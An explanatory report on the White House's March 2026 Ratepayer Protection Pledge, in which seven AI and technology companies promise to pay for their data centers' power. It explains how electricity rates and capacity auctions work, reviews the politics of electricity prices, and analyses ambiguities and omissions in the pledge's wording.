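# The White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge on Data Center Power (March 2026)

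## How electricity bills are set and what a data center adds

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), a voluntary promise to supply and pay for the electricity their new data centers need. In the *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), President Trump presented it as a guarantee that those needs "will not increase household electricity costs." The pledge matters because data centers could use more than a tenth of the country's electricity by 2030, and most of them share power plants and lines with other customers.

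A ratepayer is anyone who pays an electric utility's regulated rates, which here mostly means households and small businesses. A data center is a building full of computer servers. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), an overview written for Congress, attributes roughly half of a data center's electricity use to the computers and another 40% to the cooling systems. Companies that run very large data centers, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, are called hyperscalers.

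*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from the Department of Energy's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gives the latest official estimate. It estimates that data centers used 192 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity, and projects a share of 11.8% in 2030, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%. On that central forecast, data centers would account for about a third of the growth in US demand between 2024 and 2030. The laboratory estimated all of these figures from shipments of servers and chips. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, is only starting to ask operators directly, through voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia area that it announced in March (EIA, 2026).

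### The parts of a bill

An electricity bill covers the cost of power plants (generation), the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances (transmission), and the low-voltage lines that bring it to most homes and businesses (distribution). Regulators may also allow a utility to charge for other items, such as help for low-income customers. Generation is the largest component of the price, according to EIA's *Factors affecting electricity prices*.

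Most data centers buy from the local utility and get power from the same mix of plants as their neighbors. But the Regulatory Assistance Project (RAP), a nonprofit that advises regulators, notes in a commentary on the pledge that every significant data center connects to the grid at transmission voltage. These data centers make little use of the poles and wires on residential streets, so they rarely change what those cost. They do add to the need for power plants and high-voltage lines, whose costs make up the bulk of residential rates in most places.

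Voltage also helps explain why large customers pay less per kWh. In 2025 the average price was 17.30 cents for residential customers and 8.62 cents for industrial customers. A utility spends more to deliver power to thousands of houses than to one factory that takes it at high voltage, so the gap doesn't prove that utilities favor large customers.

### Who decides what each customer pays

About three-quarters of Americans get their electricity from investor-owned utilities, according to the Kleinman Center's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, a post on a University of Pennsylvania energy blog. These are private companies with a local monopoly on delivery. In return for the monopoly, they must have their rates approved by a state utility commission, which also decides how much profit they may earn. City-owned utilities and rural cooperatives serve most other customers, and local governments or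 the cooperatives' members usually oversee them.

*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by Beer, Chan and colleagues at the consulting firm E3, describes how a commission sets a rate. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, funded the study and reviewed it before publication. This is a reason to treat its conclusions with care, but it is less of a concern for the description of the procedure, which is standard.

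The utility first adds up its revenue requirement, the total it must collect in a year. This includes operating expenses, taxes, depreciation and a permitted return on the money it has invested. Analysts then sort these costs by what causes them: the amount of energy customers use, their demand at the busiest hours, or the number of customers. Finally, they divide each category among customer classes, such as residential, commercial and industrial. They divide energy costs, such as fuel, according to each class's consumption, and the cost of having enough capacity according to each class's contribution to peak demand. The guiding principle is cost causation, which holds that each class should pay for what it makes the utility spend.

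All this happens in a rate case, a formal proceeding in which consumer advocates, industrial customers and environmental groups can challenge the utility's figures. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that commissions also weigh affordability, simplicity and policy goals, so final rates may not match costs exactly.

The Federal Power Act of 1935 gave the federal government jurisdiction over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which power is sold for resale. It left retail rates and the choice and location of power plants mostly to the states, as the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2025) explains. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) exercises the federal authority, which includes setting wholesale transmission rates. These rates generally pass straight through into retail bills, so a state commission cannot freely set that part of the bill.

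In much of the country FERC also oversees regional grid operators, which manage the high-voltage network and run wholesale markets but do not set retail rates. The largest, PJM, serves more than 65 million people in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states from Virginia to Illinois. The Northwest, the Southwest and the Southeast have no such operator. Most of Texas has its own operator, but FERC has no jurisdiction over wholesale power there because the grid does not exchange electricity with neighboring states.

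### Who owns the power plants

A data center's effect on the generation part of a bill depends heavily on the state. In some states, one utility still owns the power plants, the transmission lines and the local wires. It forecasts demand, then plans and builds new plants or contracts for power. The commission lets it recover every prudently incurred cost from customers, plus a return, so customers bear much of the risk of a bad investment.

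Other states restructured their electricity industry late in the 20th century. There, independent companies own the plants and compete to sell power, while utilities keep the wires and buy electricity on the wholesale market for customers who have not chosen another supplier. Investors bear more of the risk of a plant proving a bad investment, but customers are more exposed to market prices. PJM includes both kinds of state. Utilities in Virginia still own power plants, while New Jersey and Maryland have restructured fully.

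Wholesale markets sell two products, the first of which is energy itself. For each hour, the grid operator ranks the plants' offers from cheapest to most expensive, accepts as many as it needs to meet demand, and pays every accepted plant the price of the most expensive offer accepted. When demand rises, the operator has to accept more expensive offers, which raises the price for all buyers.

The other product is capacity, a commitment to be available in a future year. Some plants run for only a few hours in a heat wave and could not cover their costs from energy sales alone, so PJM and some other operators also pay for availability. PJM estimates peak demand for the year and adds a reserve margin for error. Power plant owners then offer capacity at a price, as do businesses willing to cut their use when the grid is short, which is called demand response. PJM credits each plant with its likely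 output rather than its maximum. In an example from R Street's *Everything You Wanted to Know About PJM's Capacity Auction*, a 1,000-megawatt nuclear plant counts as 960 megawatts. The auction matches these offers against the capacity PJM wants to buy and sets the price for the capacity it accepts across a region, including capacity from old plants. Utilities and other suppliers pay that price and pass the cost on to their customers.

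PJM (2022) describes the auction as securing supply three years ahead, which would give investors some time to respond to a high price. Disputes over the rules have shortened that interval. PJM held the auction for the year beginning in June 2025 in July 2024, which left far too little time to build a power plant in response. According to RAP, the auction price is passed directly into the default rate that households pay in the fully restructured parts of PJM. A forecast of more data centers can therefore raise household bills through the auction, even if the local utility builds nothing to serve those data centers.

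### One data center, two results

A hypothetical utility shows why a new data center can push rates up or down. The utility has $1 billion a year in fixed costs for plants and lines and sells 10 billion kWh a year, so it must charge 10 cents per kWh to cover those costs. This example ignores fuel and other running costs. A data center then opens and draws about 230 megawatts on average, or 2 billion kWh a year.

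Suppose the utility has spare plants and lines, and its costs rise by only $100 million a year. It spreads $1.1 billion over 12 billion kWh, and the average falls to about 9.2 cents. If it has to build a plant and a long transmission line, and its costs rise by $300 million a year, the average rises to about 10.8 cents. The average stays the same if costs rise by $200 million a year, because each new kWh then costs as much as the old average.

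Which case applies depends largely on how much power the data center draws during a few hours of the year. Lawson and colleagues point out that the grid has room for new demand most of the time, because planners size it for the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. A data center that can pause some of its computing or switch to its own generators in those hours may need little new equipment. One that keeps drawing full power will need more, and its full power may be far above its average. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only around 50% of the capacity of their grid connections, though they describe this figure as poorly documented. At that ratio, the invented data center would have a connection of about 460 megawatts.

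Each customer's bill also depends on how the commission divides costs among customers. If the utility charges every customer 10.8 cents per kWh in the expensive case, the data center pays about $217 million of the $300 million it added. The other customers pay the remaining $83 million, and a household that uses 10,000 kWh a year pays about $83 more. Charging one group of customers for costs that another group caused is called cost shifting. The commission could prevent it by charging the data center the full $300 million, or 15 cents per kWh, which would keep everyone else's rate at 10 cents.

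In the cheap case, a uniform rate instead saves existing customers $83 million, because the data center helps pay for equipment that was already there. They would lose that saving if the data center negotiated a special rate that covered only its own $100 million in costs. A company can therefore pay for what it adds without helping with the shared costs.

Real cases are harder because much of the spending serves several groups of customers at once. Suppose the same utility builds a line for general use that costs $120 million a year. The data center uses a sixth of all the energy, so dividing the cost by energy use would assign it $20 million. But the data center runs steadily, while the other customers' use rises and falls. If their peak is twice their average, the data center accounts for about 9% of total demand at the busiest hour, and dividing the cost by peak demand would assign it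 $11 million. Either method is arguably consistent with cost causation. Timing is also a problem, because rates typically change only every few years and a large data center can open between two rate cases.

### When the demand does not last

Suppose the utility has committed to the extra $300 million a year and the data center closes or never opens. Costs stay at $1.3 billion, but sales are only 10 billion kWh, so the rate for the remaining customers rises to 13 cents. The unpaid cost of equipment built for demand that has gone or never came is called a stranded cost. The other customers pay it unless the commission rules that some of the spending was imprudent and makes shareholders absorb that part, or the utility finds another buyer for the power.

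RAP recalls that this happened in the 1980s, when utilities in much of the country had planned for large growth in demand that failed to arrive. Today's forecasts are also uncertain. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, cite an estimate from the research firm Sightline Climate that as much as half of the large data centers in the 2026 pipeline might not materialize. They list an AI bust and more efficient chips among the developments that could leave utilities with too much equipment.

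The usual protection is a take-or-pay contract, which requires the customer to pay for the power or equipment it has reserved even if it doesn't use it. Utilities increasingly write such terms into a large-load tariff, a separate set of rates and contract conditions for very large customers. In November 2025, Virginia's commission created such a rate class for customers with demand of 25 megawatts or more. According to Klaus and MacCarthy, those customers must sign up for at least 14 years, post collateral, and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution they contracted for and 60% of the generation.

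Minimum payments like these reduce a stranded cost but don't eliminate it. If $100 million of the invented utility's extra cost were for lines and $200 million for power plants, and the departed data center had to cover those same percentages of each, it would keep paying $205 million a year. The other customers would pay just under 11 cents instead of 13, but only until the 14-year contract ended, and a power plant can easily last longer than that.

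Beer and colleagues counted at least 38 new large-load tariffs with such protections between 2018 and 2026, 30 of them in 2025 and 2026. Most are too new to have been through a downturn, and the study lists their performance over time as a question for further research.

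## Electricity-price politics and the road to the signing

Rising electricity bills were especially awkward for Trump because he had promised to cut them in half. At a campaign rally in Asheville, North Carolina, on August 14, 2024, he set a goal of "slashing energy and electricity prices by half — at least," according to The Daily Wire's *Trump Commits To Slashing Energy Prices By Half*. He gave himself 12 months, "at a maximum 18 months." *Donald Trump’s economic pitch derailed by off-message rants at North Carolina rally* (Barrow, 2024) reported that he also spoke of a cut of "50 to 70%" but immediately hedged, predicting that disappointed voters would say he "still got it down a lot." Two weeks later, in Potterville, Michigan, Trump repeated the 12-month goal and promised to declare a national emergency on energy, according to *Trump says he’ll declare national emergency on energy* (Cama,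 2024).

Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and declared a national energy emergency that day. A year later, gasoline was about 20% cheaper but electricity rates were still rising, according to Michigan Public's *Trump promised to cut energy bills in half* (2026). His 18-month deadline for halving electricity prices passed on July 20, 2026. In Reason's *Trump's 18-Month Deadline To Cut Electricity Prices in Half Has Arrived* (2026), Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "an impossible promise to deliver on" because the federal government has little involvement in retail rates.

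### The record since January 2025

*Families Paid Even More For Electricity Under Trump Than Previously Projected*, from the Joint Economic Committee Minority, reports that the average household paid $110 more for electricity in 2025 than in 2024. That was a 6.4% increase, which implies a 2025 bill of roughly $1,830. The committee's Democrats had a political interest in the result, but they calculated it from public EIA data.

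A household's bill depends on both the price of electricity and how much it uses. According to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), the agency calculates the average residential price by dividing revenue from residential customers by the kWh sold to them. It doesn't collect the rates that utilities charge. The table gives this average for six months. The 2025 figures come from Utility Dive, a trade publication, and YCharts' *US Electric Utility Residential Retail Price* (2025). Those for January and April 2026 come from YCharts' *US Average Retail Price of Electricity in the Residential Sector* (2026) and Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The newest row relies on Observer Today's *State electric prices 56% higher than U.S. average* (2026), which gives the national change and New York's price relative to the national average.

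| Month | Average residential price (cents per kWh) | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 18.07 | +7.4% |
| October 2025 | 17.98 | +5.2% |
| January 2026 | 17.45 | +9.5% |
| April 2026 | 18.83 | +7.3% |
| August 2026 | 18.16 | +3.4% |
| September 2026 | about 18.2 | +0.7% |

Prices were higher than a year earlier in each of these months, but the increase was much smaller by late summer 2026. The September figure overstates the slowdown because the price had jumped by about 3% between August and September 2025, which raised the base for comparison. The price hardly moved between the same months of 2026. From September 2024 to September 2026, it rose by about 8%.

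The pledge is unlikely to explain the slowdown. It concerns the costs of new data centers, and only six months had passed since the signing. That is too short to build most power plants or for many utilities to complete a new rate case.

Household electricity bills rose even as price growth slowed. Utilities sold households 7.9% more electricity in August 2026 than in August 2025, and most states had more need for air conditioning. Since the price was also 3.4% higher, households' total spending on electricity rose by almost 12%. Heatmap News' *Electricity Bills Were Higher Than Ever in July* (2026) puts the average July bill at $217, an estimate the outlet produced with MIT.

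Further increases may follow. Utilities asked state regulators for $9.2 billion in rate increases in the second quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier, according to Utility Dive figures cited by Reason. Regulators can grant less than a utility requests.

### Why the starting month matters

When Trump's deadline arrived in July, people were citing a much larger figure. Reason reported that residential rates had risen 18% between January 2025 and April 2026, the latest month then available, and 7.3% between April 2025 and April 2026. Both figures are correct, but the first compares a winter month with a spring month.

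EIA's average price changes with the seasons even if utilities don't change their rates. One reason is that many households pay a fixed monthly charge plus a rate for each kWh. Suppose a household pays $15 a month plus 15 cents per kWh. In a cold January it uses 1,000 kWh and pays $165, or 16.5 cents per kWh. In a mild April it uses 600 kWh and pays $105, or 17.5 cents per kWh. Its average price rises 6% even though its rate stays the same and its bill falls by $60.

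The national figures follow this pattern. The average rose 10% from January to April 2025, from 15.94 cents to 17.55 cents, and rose again by 8% between January and April 2026. Higher rates probably caused some of each increase, but the repetition suggests that much of it was seasonal. The 18% figure combines the 10% rise in early 2025 with the 7.3% rise over the following year.

Other critics of the administration also measured from January 2025, when the price was unusually low. *An Affordability Crisis of Trump’s Own Making* (2026), from the environmental group NRDC, gives an increase of 16% as of May 2026, and Senate Democrats' *Trump’s Broken Promise to Lower Your Energy Bills* gives "up to 13 percent." The increase from January 2025 to January 2026 was 9.5%, which is a fairer measure of Trump's first year. Comparing different months can also make the administration's record look better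 than it is. The price fell by more than 3% between April and September 2026, but that doesn't show that electricity was getting cheaper.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns against using its own average electricity prices to measure change over time and recommends its consumer price index instead, according to FRED's *Average Price* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database. Electricity prices rose 5.5% in the year to July 2025, according to bureau data in a CNN report quoted by Political Wire (2025). All of these measures contradict a promise to halve prices, so critics could make their case without the 18% figure.

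### From more supply to who pays

By the fall of 2025, electricity rates were an election issue. In New Jersey, a 22% jump in rates dominated the race for governor, according to a *New York Times* headline listed by the advocacy group Climate Power. Prices were also rising fast elsewhere in PJM's territory. Utility Dive reported that the average price across all customer types in November 2025 was 20.3% higher than a year earlier in Pennsylvania and 18.6% higher in Ohio, compared with 6.8% nationally. News coverage increasingly linked the higher prices to data centers, although how much they contributed is disputed.

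The administration had treated high prices mainly as a supply problem. It kept aging coal plants open and promoted oil and gas production while holding back wind and solar power, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump coming up short on promise to cut electricity costs*. Trump's idea that technology companies should build their own power plants began as part of this approach. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, later traced the pledge to Trump's speech at the release of the administration's AI action plan in July 2025.

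At the March signing, Trump said the option for companies to generate their own electricity "really was not about cost." He said nobody could double the capacity of an old grid in months or years, so the companies would have to supply their own power. In return, the government would give them fast permits. This would help a company that could not get enough power from its utility, whether or not it also protected households.

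In January 2026, the White House and governors in PJM's territory agreed on a plan to make data centers pay for new power plants there, and Microsoft promised to keep its data centers from raising residents' electricity prices.

By this time the backlash against data centers was also dividing Trump's party. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that congressional Republicans disagreed about how to regulate the technology and that a growing number of voters viewed data centers and AI negatively, with midterm elections due in November. It described the pledge as a shift from Trump's full support for data centers. Trump still wanted the companies to build as much as possible, so "shift" may be too strong a word. He added a condition about costs, which he hoped would make the building more acceptable.

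### The State of the Union announcement

Trump announced the pledge in his State of the Union address on February 24. He said many Americans were concerned that data centers "could unfairly drive up their electric utility bills," so he had negotiated an agreement that gave major technology companies "the obligation to provide for their own power needs." He said the companies could build power plants "as part of their factory," so that nobody's prices would rise, and that in many cases a community's prices would go "very substantially down."

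Trump did not name the companies, and the White House did not immediately respond when NOTUS asked for more information. One company, the AI developer Anthropic, identified itself. Its head of external affairs, Sarah Heck, said it was joining and had committed to cover "100% of electricity price increases that consumers face from our data centers." This promise addressed the effect on other customers, while Trump had talked about where a company gets its power. A company could keep such a promise without building anything, but someone would first have to calculate how much its data centers had raised prices.

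Anthropic was not among the seven companies that signed the pledge eight days later.

### The March 4 roundtable

The signing took place at a White House event on March 4. Senate Democrats' *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable* (2026) is a transcript of it, complete except for a gap in the video. These people represented the companies:

| Company | Representative | Position, as Trump introduced them |
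|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Matt Garman | Chief executive of Amazon Web Services, its cloud business |
| Google | Ruth Porat | President |
| Meta | Dina Powell McCormick | President |
| Microsoft | Brad Smith | President |
| OpenAI | Brad Lightcap | Chief operating officer |
| Oracle | Clay Magouyrk | Chief executive |
| xAI | Gwynne Shotwell | None given |

Each was to sign a copy of the pledge, while Trump signed the proclamation announcing it. The White House expanded the pledge in July.

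Trump also introduced House Speaker Mike Johnson, Energy Secretary Chris Wright, several Republican members of Congress and four FERC commissioners. He called the commissioners "the most powerful people in the country" and asked them for approvals. He introduced no state regulators or utility executives, although state commissions and utilities usually decide how much of a data center's cost households pay.

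Trump said the companies "need some PR help" because people think a new data center will raise electricity prices. He denied that this was happening, then immediately promised that it would stop in the areas where it had happened. Later he said that the early data centers had connected to electric utilities, and that they "end up raising the rates." He noted that communities had rejected some projects for this reason, and he expected the pledge to reverse their attitude. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, presented the pledge as a better answer than the ban on new data centers that he attributed to Senator Bernie Sanders.

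The speakers made different promises about prices. Kratsios and Sacks said data centers would not raise household costs, which is also the claim in the proclamation. Households could still face higher bills for other reasons, such as storm repairs or more expensive fuel. Wright went further and said the seven companies would help "stop the rise in electricity prices." Trump promised a reduction that would take "a little while but not long," without giving a figure or date.

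Trump explained that the companies would build more generation than they needed and sell the surplus "at very low prices into the grid." Additional supply can lower wholesale prices, but a company has little reason to pay for a plant much larger than it needs and then sell the output cheaply. In Trump's summary of the pledge, the companies would add capacity to the grid only "where possible."

Wright cited multiyear rate freezes announced by some states working with the companies, and said that Indiana had the first filing for a rate reduction. Powell McCormick said that Meta had lowered costs for Louisiana customers by an estimated $650 million over 15 years, or about $43 million a year. Porat said that a Google project would contribute more than $1 billion toward lowering costs for Arkansas customers. The Meta and Google figures are the companies' own and describe deals they had already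 made, so they can't show what the pledge itself would change.

### Building a plant or buying the power

Trump called the pledge "sort of my idea" and summed it up as "Build your own power plant." But when he went through its commitments, he said the companies would "provide or pay for" all the generation and electricity they needed. He then returned to the simpler version, saying they would make their own electricity and were "not going to be taking from the grid."

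The signed text allows a wider choice. Porat described it as a call to "build, bring or buy" energy, so a company can stay on the public grid and buy power without owning a plant. Other commitments on Trump's list assume that many companies will do so. Companies are to negotiate separate rates with utilities and pay for improvements to the existing power delivery system, and a data center with no grid connection would need neither.

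The companies' plans also varied. Shotwell's plan for xAI came closest to what Trump had described. She said the company would develop 1.2 gigawatts of power as the main source for its supercomputers near the Tennessee-Mississippi border, and would do the same for every additional data center. Porat said Google had contracted to add more than 7,800 megawatts of new generation to the Texas grid. Google was also about to buy a developer, Intersect Power, so that it could put data centers next to new power plants where possible.

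The choice matters to households because only a data center with no grid connection stays out of the utility's rates. If a data center is connected, household bills still depend on how the state commission divides the costs.

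## What the seven companies promised and what the text leaves out

The pledge is less than two pages long. In its central sentence, the companies "agree to protect American consumers from price hikes" caused by data centers and to lower electricity costs in the long term, "including by" carrying out five commitments. The words "including by" suggest that the five commitments are ways of keeping a larger promise about prices. On that reading, a company could carry out all five and still break that promise if its data centers raised other people's bills.

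The strongest wording in the White House text is that companies will pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure "no matter what." It comes just before the central sentence, in a passage about what Trump "is calling on" companies to do, so strictly read, it is his request and not the companies' promise. The Environmental Protection Agency dropped this distinction when it announced the July expansion of the pledge, writing that companies that sign "are committing" to pay the full cost no matter what (EPA, 2026).

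Suppose one of the seven companies builds a data center with a 1-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) connection to the local utility. The data center uses half of that on average, or about 4.4 billion kWh a year, but sometimes draws the full gigawatt. Even if the company intends to keep all five commitments, people reading the text in good faith could disagree about whether it has kept them.

### New power supply

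Each company must "build, bring, or buy" the new generation and electricity for its "new energy demands" and pay the full cost. The power has to come from plants that are "new or otherwise additive," but the text doesn't define either term.

Suppose the company pays for 2,000 megawatts of new solar farms, which on average produce a quarter of their maximum output. Over a year they generate as much electricity as the data center uses. But on a winter evening they produce nothing, and the data center may draw a full gigawatt from plants that also serve other customers. The company has therefore brought enough power if demand is measured by the year, but not if it is measured by the hour.

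Dunkle Werner and Levinson (2025) describe a stricter definition that some regulators and electricity users have proposed. To get credit for using clean power, a company would need power from newly built, nearby plants that generate it in the same hour the company uses electricity. The solar farms would fail the hourly requirement. The pledge has no requirements for time or place, so even solar farms in another part of the country might count.

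It is also unclear how new a plant must be. The law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* suggests that existing contracts with projects under construction, restarted nuclear plants and new gas plants could all arguably qualify. A company that signed a contract in 2025 for a plant already under construction could assign that power to its new data center, even though the plant might have opened anyway.

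Old plants are harder to classify. R Street Institute's *State utility laws are the primary barrier to Trump's AI ratepayer protection* interprets the commitment as barring contracts with existing power sources. The think tank, which favors competitive markets, thinks this concedes too much, because electricity law generally lets any customer contract with new or existing suppliers. But the phrase "otherwise additive" seems to allow power from an old plant that would have closed without the company's money. The company would then need to show that the owner had planned to close it, and the text gives no standard of proof.

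Two of the companies' projects differ in how well they fit the supply commitment. Google plans to help reopen the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. That would add supply even though the plant is old. In Michigan, Oracle and the developer Related Digital are drawing on the existing resources of the utility DTE Energy, along with batteries that the project pays for. Batteries store electricity but don't generate it, so this arrangement doesn't easily fit the commitment. DTE says the arrangement protects existing customers' rates. If so, the project could satisfy the larger promise about prices without satisfying the commitment on supply.

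The text also sets no deadline for new supply. If the data center opens in 2028 and the company's new plant in 2031, the data center will take about 13 billion kWh from existing plants in the meantime, and the company could say throughout that it was keeping its promise. Anthropic's separate promise to cover price increases includes those that occur before new supply is running, according to Power Magazine.

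The promise to add capacity for the wider public "where possible" is the weakest part of the supply commitment. A company can nearly always give a reason why extra capacity was impractical, and nobody is responsible for checking that reason.

### Delivery upgrades

Each company agrees to pay for "all new power delivery infrastructure upgrades required to service" its data center. This includes "adequate network upgrade costs," meaning the cost of work on the shared transmission grid beyond the data center's own connection. Suppose a utility builds an $80 million substation that serves only the data center and a $600 million transmission line that also helps other customers. The company would clearly owe the $80 million, but how much of the $600 million is "adequate" is open to dispute.

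If a utility builds a $600 million line that it would not have built without a data center, the company could pay the full cost or a share proportional to its benefit. Under the second approach, a company whose data center receives 60% of the line's benefits would pay $360 million and leave $240 million to other customers. R Street Institute describes both approaches and notes that regulators abandoned the first for large projects about two decades ago. FERC instead requires costs to be "roughly commensurate" with benefits. The company could therefore follow the federal standard and still leave other customers with a charge they would not otherwise have had.

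Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, argues that a data center should pay fully for both the existing grid and the upgrades because it needs both. If its share of the existing grid costs $50 million a year and its upgrades cost $60 million a year, a utility following a 1994 FERC policy charges the higher of the two amounts, $60 million, rather than the $110 million total. FERC adopted the policy because it thought utilities would otherwise overcharge competing power producers by making them pay twice for the same capacity.

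The company could say that $60 million covers the whole upgrade, as it promised. Peskoe would say that the company is using the existing network without contributing to it. The company has the better argument on the wording, because the commitment covers only new upgrades, but Peskoe's position fits better with Trump's call for companies to pay the "full cost" of their infrastructure.

The company may also be unable to keep this promise by itself. In *The data center boom is colliding with the grid's hardest problems* (2026), an interview published by the Salata Institute, a Harvard climate institute, Peskoe points out that utilities write the rates and file them with regulators, while data centers are only customers. If the company offers to pay for the whole line but the utility spreads the cost across everyone's rates, households would still pay, even though the company has arguably done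 its part.

### Payment for unused power

The companies agree to "voluntarily negotiate new, separate rate structures" with utilities and state governments wherever they build. They also agree to pay those rates for the power and equipment that utilities bring online for them, "whether they use the electricity or not." In practice this is a take-or-pay contract, and many utilities already have tariffs with similar terms. Peskoe told the Salata Institute that this may be the most achievable part of the pledge, though the size of the payment remains unresolved.

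The pledge commits each company to negotiate with its utility but doesn't require them to reach an agreement. If talks fail, the company could take service under the ordinary industrial rate and still say that it had negotiated in good faith. The wording also leaves it unclear whether signing up for an existing large-load tariff counts as negotiating a "new" one, though a sensible reader would probably accept that if the tariff protected other customers.

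Suppose the talks succeed and the company signs a contract for 1,000 megawatts with Virginia's minimum for generation, which makes it pay for at least 60% of the contracted amount. Demand for the company's services then drops, and the data center never draws more than 300 megawatts. The company pays for 600 megawatts of generation. That meets the literal commitment to pay "these rates" whether or not it uses the electricity. But the utility arranged for 1,000 megawatts, and a reader who expected the company to pay the full cost would want it to cover the other 400.

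The text gives no length for the contracts either. Peskoe says they often last 10 to 15 years, while customers pay for a transmission line over 20, 30 or even 40 years. If the company agreed to pay for the whole $600 million line in equal parts over 40 years, it would pay $15 million a year, ignoring interest. If it left after 15 years, it would have paid $225 million, and the remaining $375 million would fall to other customers unless the utility found a new user for the line.

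A cancellation before the data center opens could be worse. The promise covers power and infrastructure that "are brought online." If the company cancels after the utility has spent $200 million on a half-finished line, the commitment, read literally, doesn't cover that line because it has not come online and may never do so. Yet the commitment seems meant to prevent this kind of stranded cost. A well-written contract would require the company to post collateral before construction starts, but the pledge doesn't mention collateral.

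### Local jobs and backup power

The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, counts only the commitments on supply, upgrades and unused power as protection for other ratepayers. The other two commitments are about jobs and reliability.

On jobs, companies agree to invest in the communities where they build, including by hiring local people and setting up training programs. The text doesn't specify a number of jobs or an amount of money, define "local", or distinguish construction work from permanent positions. Suppose the imagined data center employs 2,000 people during construction, 300 of them from the county, and the company pays for a short training course. The company would have done everything on the list, though residents who expected most of the jobs could reasonably feel otherwise. At the signing, Google's Ruth Porat repeated a commitment to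 train 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 new apprentices across the country, but these national figures don't show what any one community will get.

In the reliability commitment, the companies promise to work with grid operators and to make backup generation available "whenever possible" when power is scarce. Suppose a data center that draws up to a gigawatt has enough diesel generators to run without the grid. If the grid operator runs short of power during a heat wave, the company could switch to its generators, and the drop in demand could help prevent a blackout.

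It is debatable whether that makes the generators "available." Trump told the audience at the signing that companies would "contribute back up power to local grids," according to the Senate Democrats transcript, which suggests sending electricity to the grid. Generators wired to serve only one building can't do that. Porat said Google also shifts computing work during extreme weather, which requires no generator. Either method should relieve the grid, though the pledge's text mentions only backup generation.

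"Whenever possible" is harder to judge. If the company refuses on the third day of the heat wave because it is running low on fuel and worries about its own customers, it could honestly believe that helping is no longer possible, and the grid operator might disagree. The text doesn't specify who decides, or whether the company can charge for its help. PJM already pays for demand response, and other customers bear that cost.

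Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman from California, said at the signing that data centers near Reno, Nevada, had already run their generators when California faced blackouts. His is only one supporter's account, but it suggests that at least part of the commitment was existing practice.

### What is missing from the text

The largest omission is a baseline for measuring price increases. Suppose the average household near the imagined data center paid $150 a month before it opened and pays $162 a year later. The utility attributes $7 of the increase to fuel and storm repairs and $5 to higher wholesale prices. Other new data centers, including some from companies that didn't sign, are also pushing up those prices. To check whether the company has kept its promise, someone would have to estimate what the bill would have been without its data center. The pledge has no method for this, and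 the company, the utility and a consumer advocate would probably choose different ones. The pledge also has no rule for dividing responsibility among several companies that raise prices together.

The text also has no deadline, reporting requirement, auditor or penalty, which are basic features of an enforceable agreement. Kratsios said that by signing, the companies were "making themselves accountable" to Trump and to the American people, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). But the public can't hold a company to account without information about its contracts and costs. The White House later set up a web page for the pledge that lists more than 300 participating organizations but has no figures on what any of them has built or paid.

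Existing data centers are largely outside the commitments. The supply promise applies to "new energy demands," and the delivery promise applies to "new" upgrades. If a company expanded an existing data center, the added demand would presumably count. If it kept running the data center on utility power without expanding it, it would have no clear duty to add supply. Trump's call for companies to pay the full cost of "building and operating data centers" is not limited to new demand or upgrades, so a reader who relied on that passage could conclude that existing data centers are covered.

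The text also has no rule for a data center that one company owns and another rents. This arrangement is common. OpenAI, for example, relies on partners such as Microsoft and Oracle for much of its computing. If a signer rents a data center from a developer that hasn't signed, it could argue that the building isn't one of "their data centers." The July expansion partly addressed this by adding many developers to the pledge. According to Power Magazine, Anthropic has acknowledged a similar gap in its own commitment and says it is still working out how its use of rented data centers affects ratepayers.

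The pledge contains no commitments on energy sources, emissions or water. A coal plant and a solar farm count equally as new supply. Trump told the companies to forget about wind power and praised gas and coal, but the text doesn't include these preferences. Some companies made separate promises that don't apply to the others. For example, xAI's Gwynne Shotwell said the company would build water recycling plants to protect about 4.7 billion gallons a year in the aquifer under Memphis.

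Small businesses get less specific protection than households. The pledge opens by mentioning benefits for "all American households and businesses," and its central promise is to "consumers," which could include a bakery or a repair shop. But on delivery costs, the companies commit only to keeping them away from "the ordinary household," and Sacks described the promise as one to "residential consumers." A state commission could raise rates for small commercial customers to cover part of a new line's cost and leave household rates unchanged, and the company could still say it had protected every household.

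### A guarantee in a proclamation

The word "guarantee" appears in Proclamation 11014, which Trump signed, but not in the pledge itself. The companies signed a more qualified version of the promise.

The White House also issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, which leaves out several of the limiting words. The table compares the three documents.

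| Subject | Pledge | Proclamation 11014 | Fact sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on prices | Protect consumers from "price hikes" | "Guarantee" of no increase in household costs | Protect Americans from "price hikes" |
| Demand that new supply must meet | "New energy demands" | "Energy demands" | Not specified |
| Shared grid upgrades | "Adequate" costs | No separate mention; "all new" delivery upgrades | No separate mention; "all" delivery upgrades |
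| Separate rates | "Voluntarily negotiate" | "Voluntarily negotiate" | "Negotiate" |
| Backup generation | "Whenever possible" | Not mentioned | No such limit |

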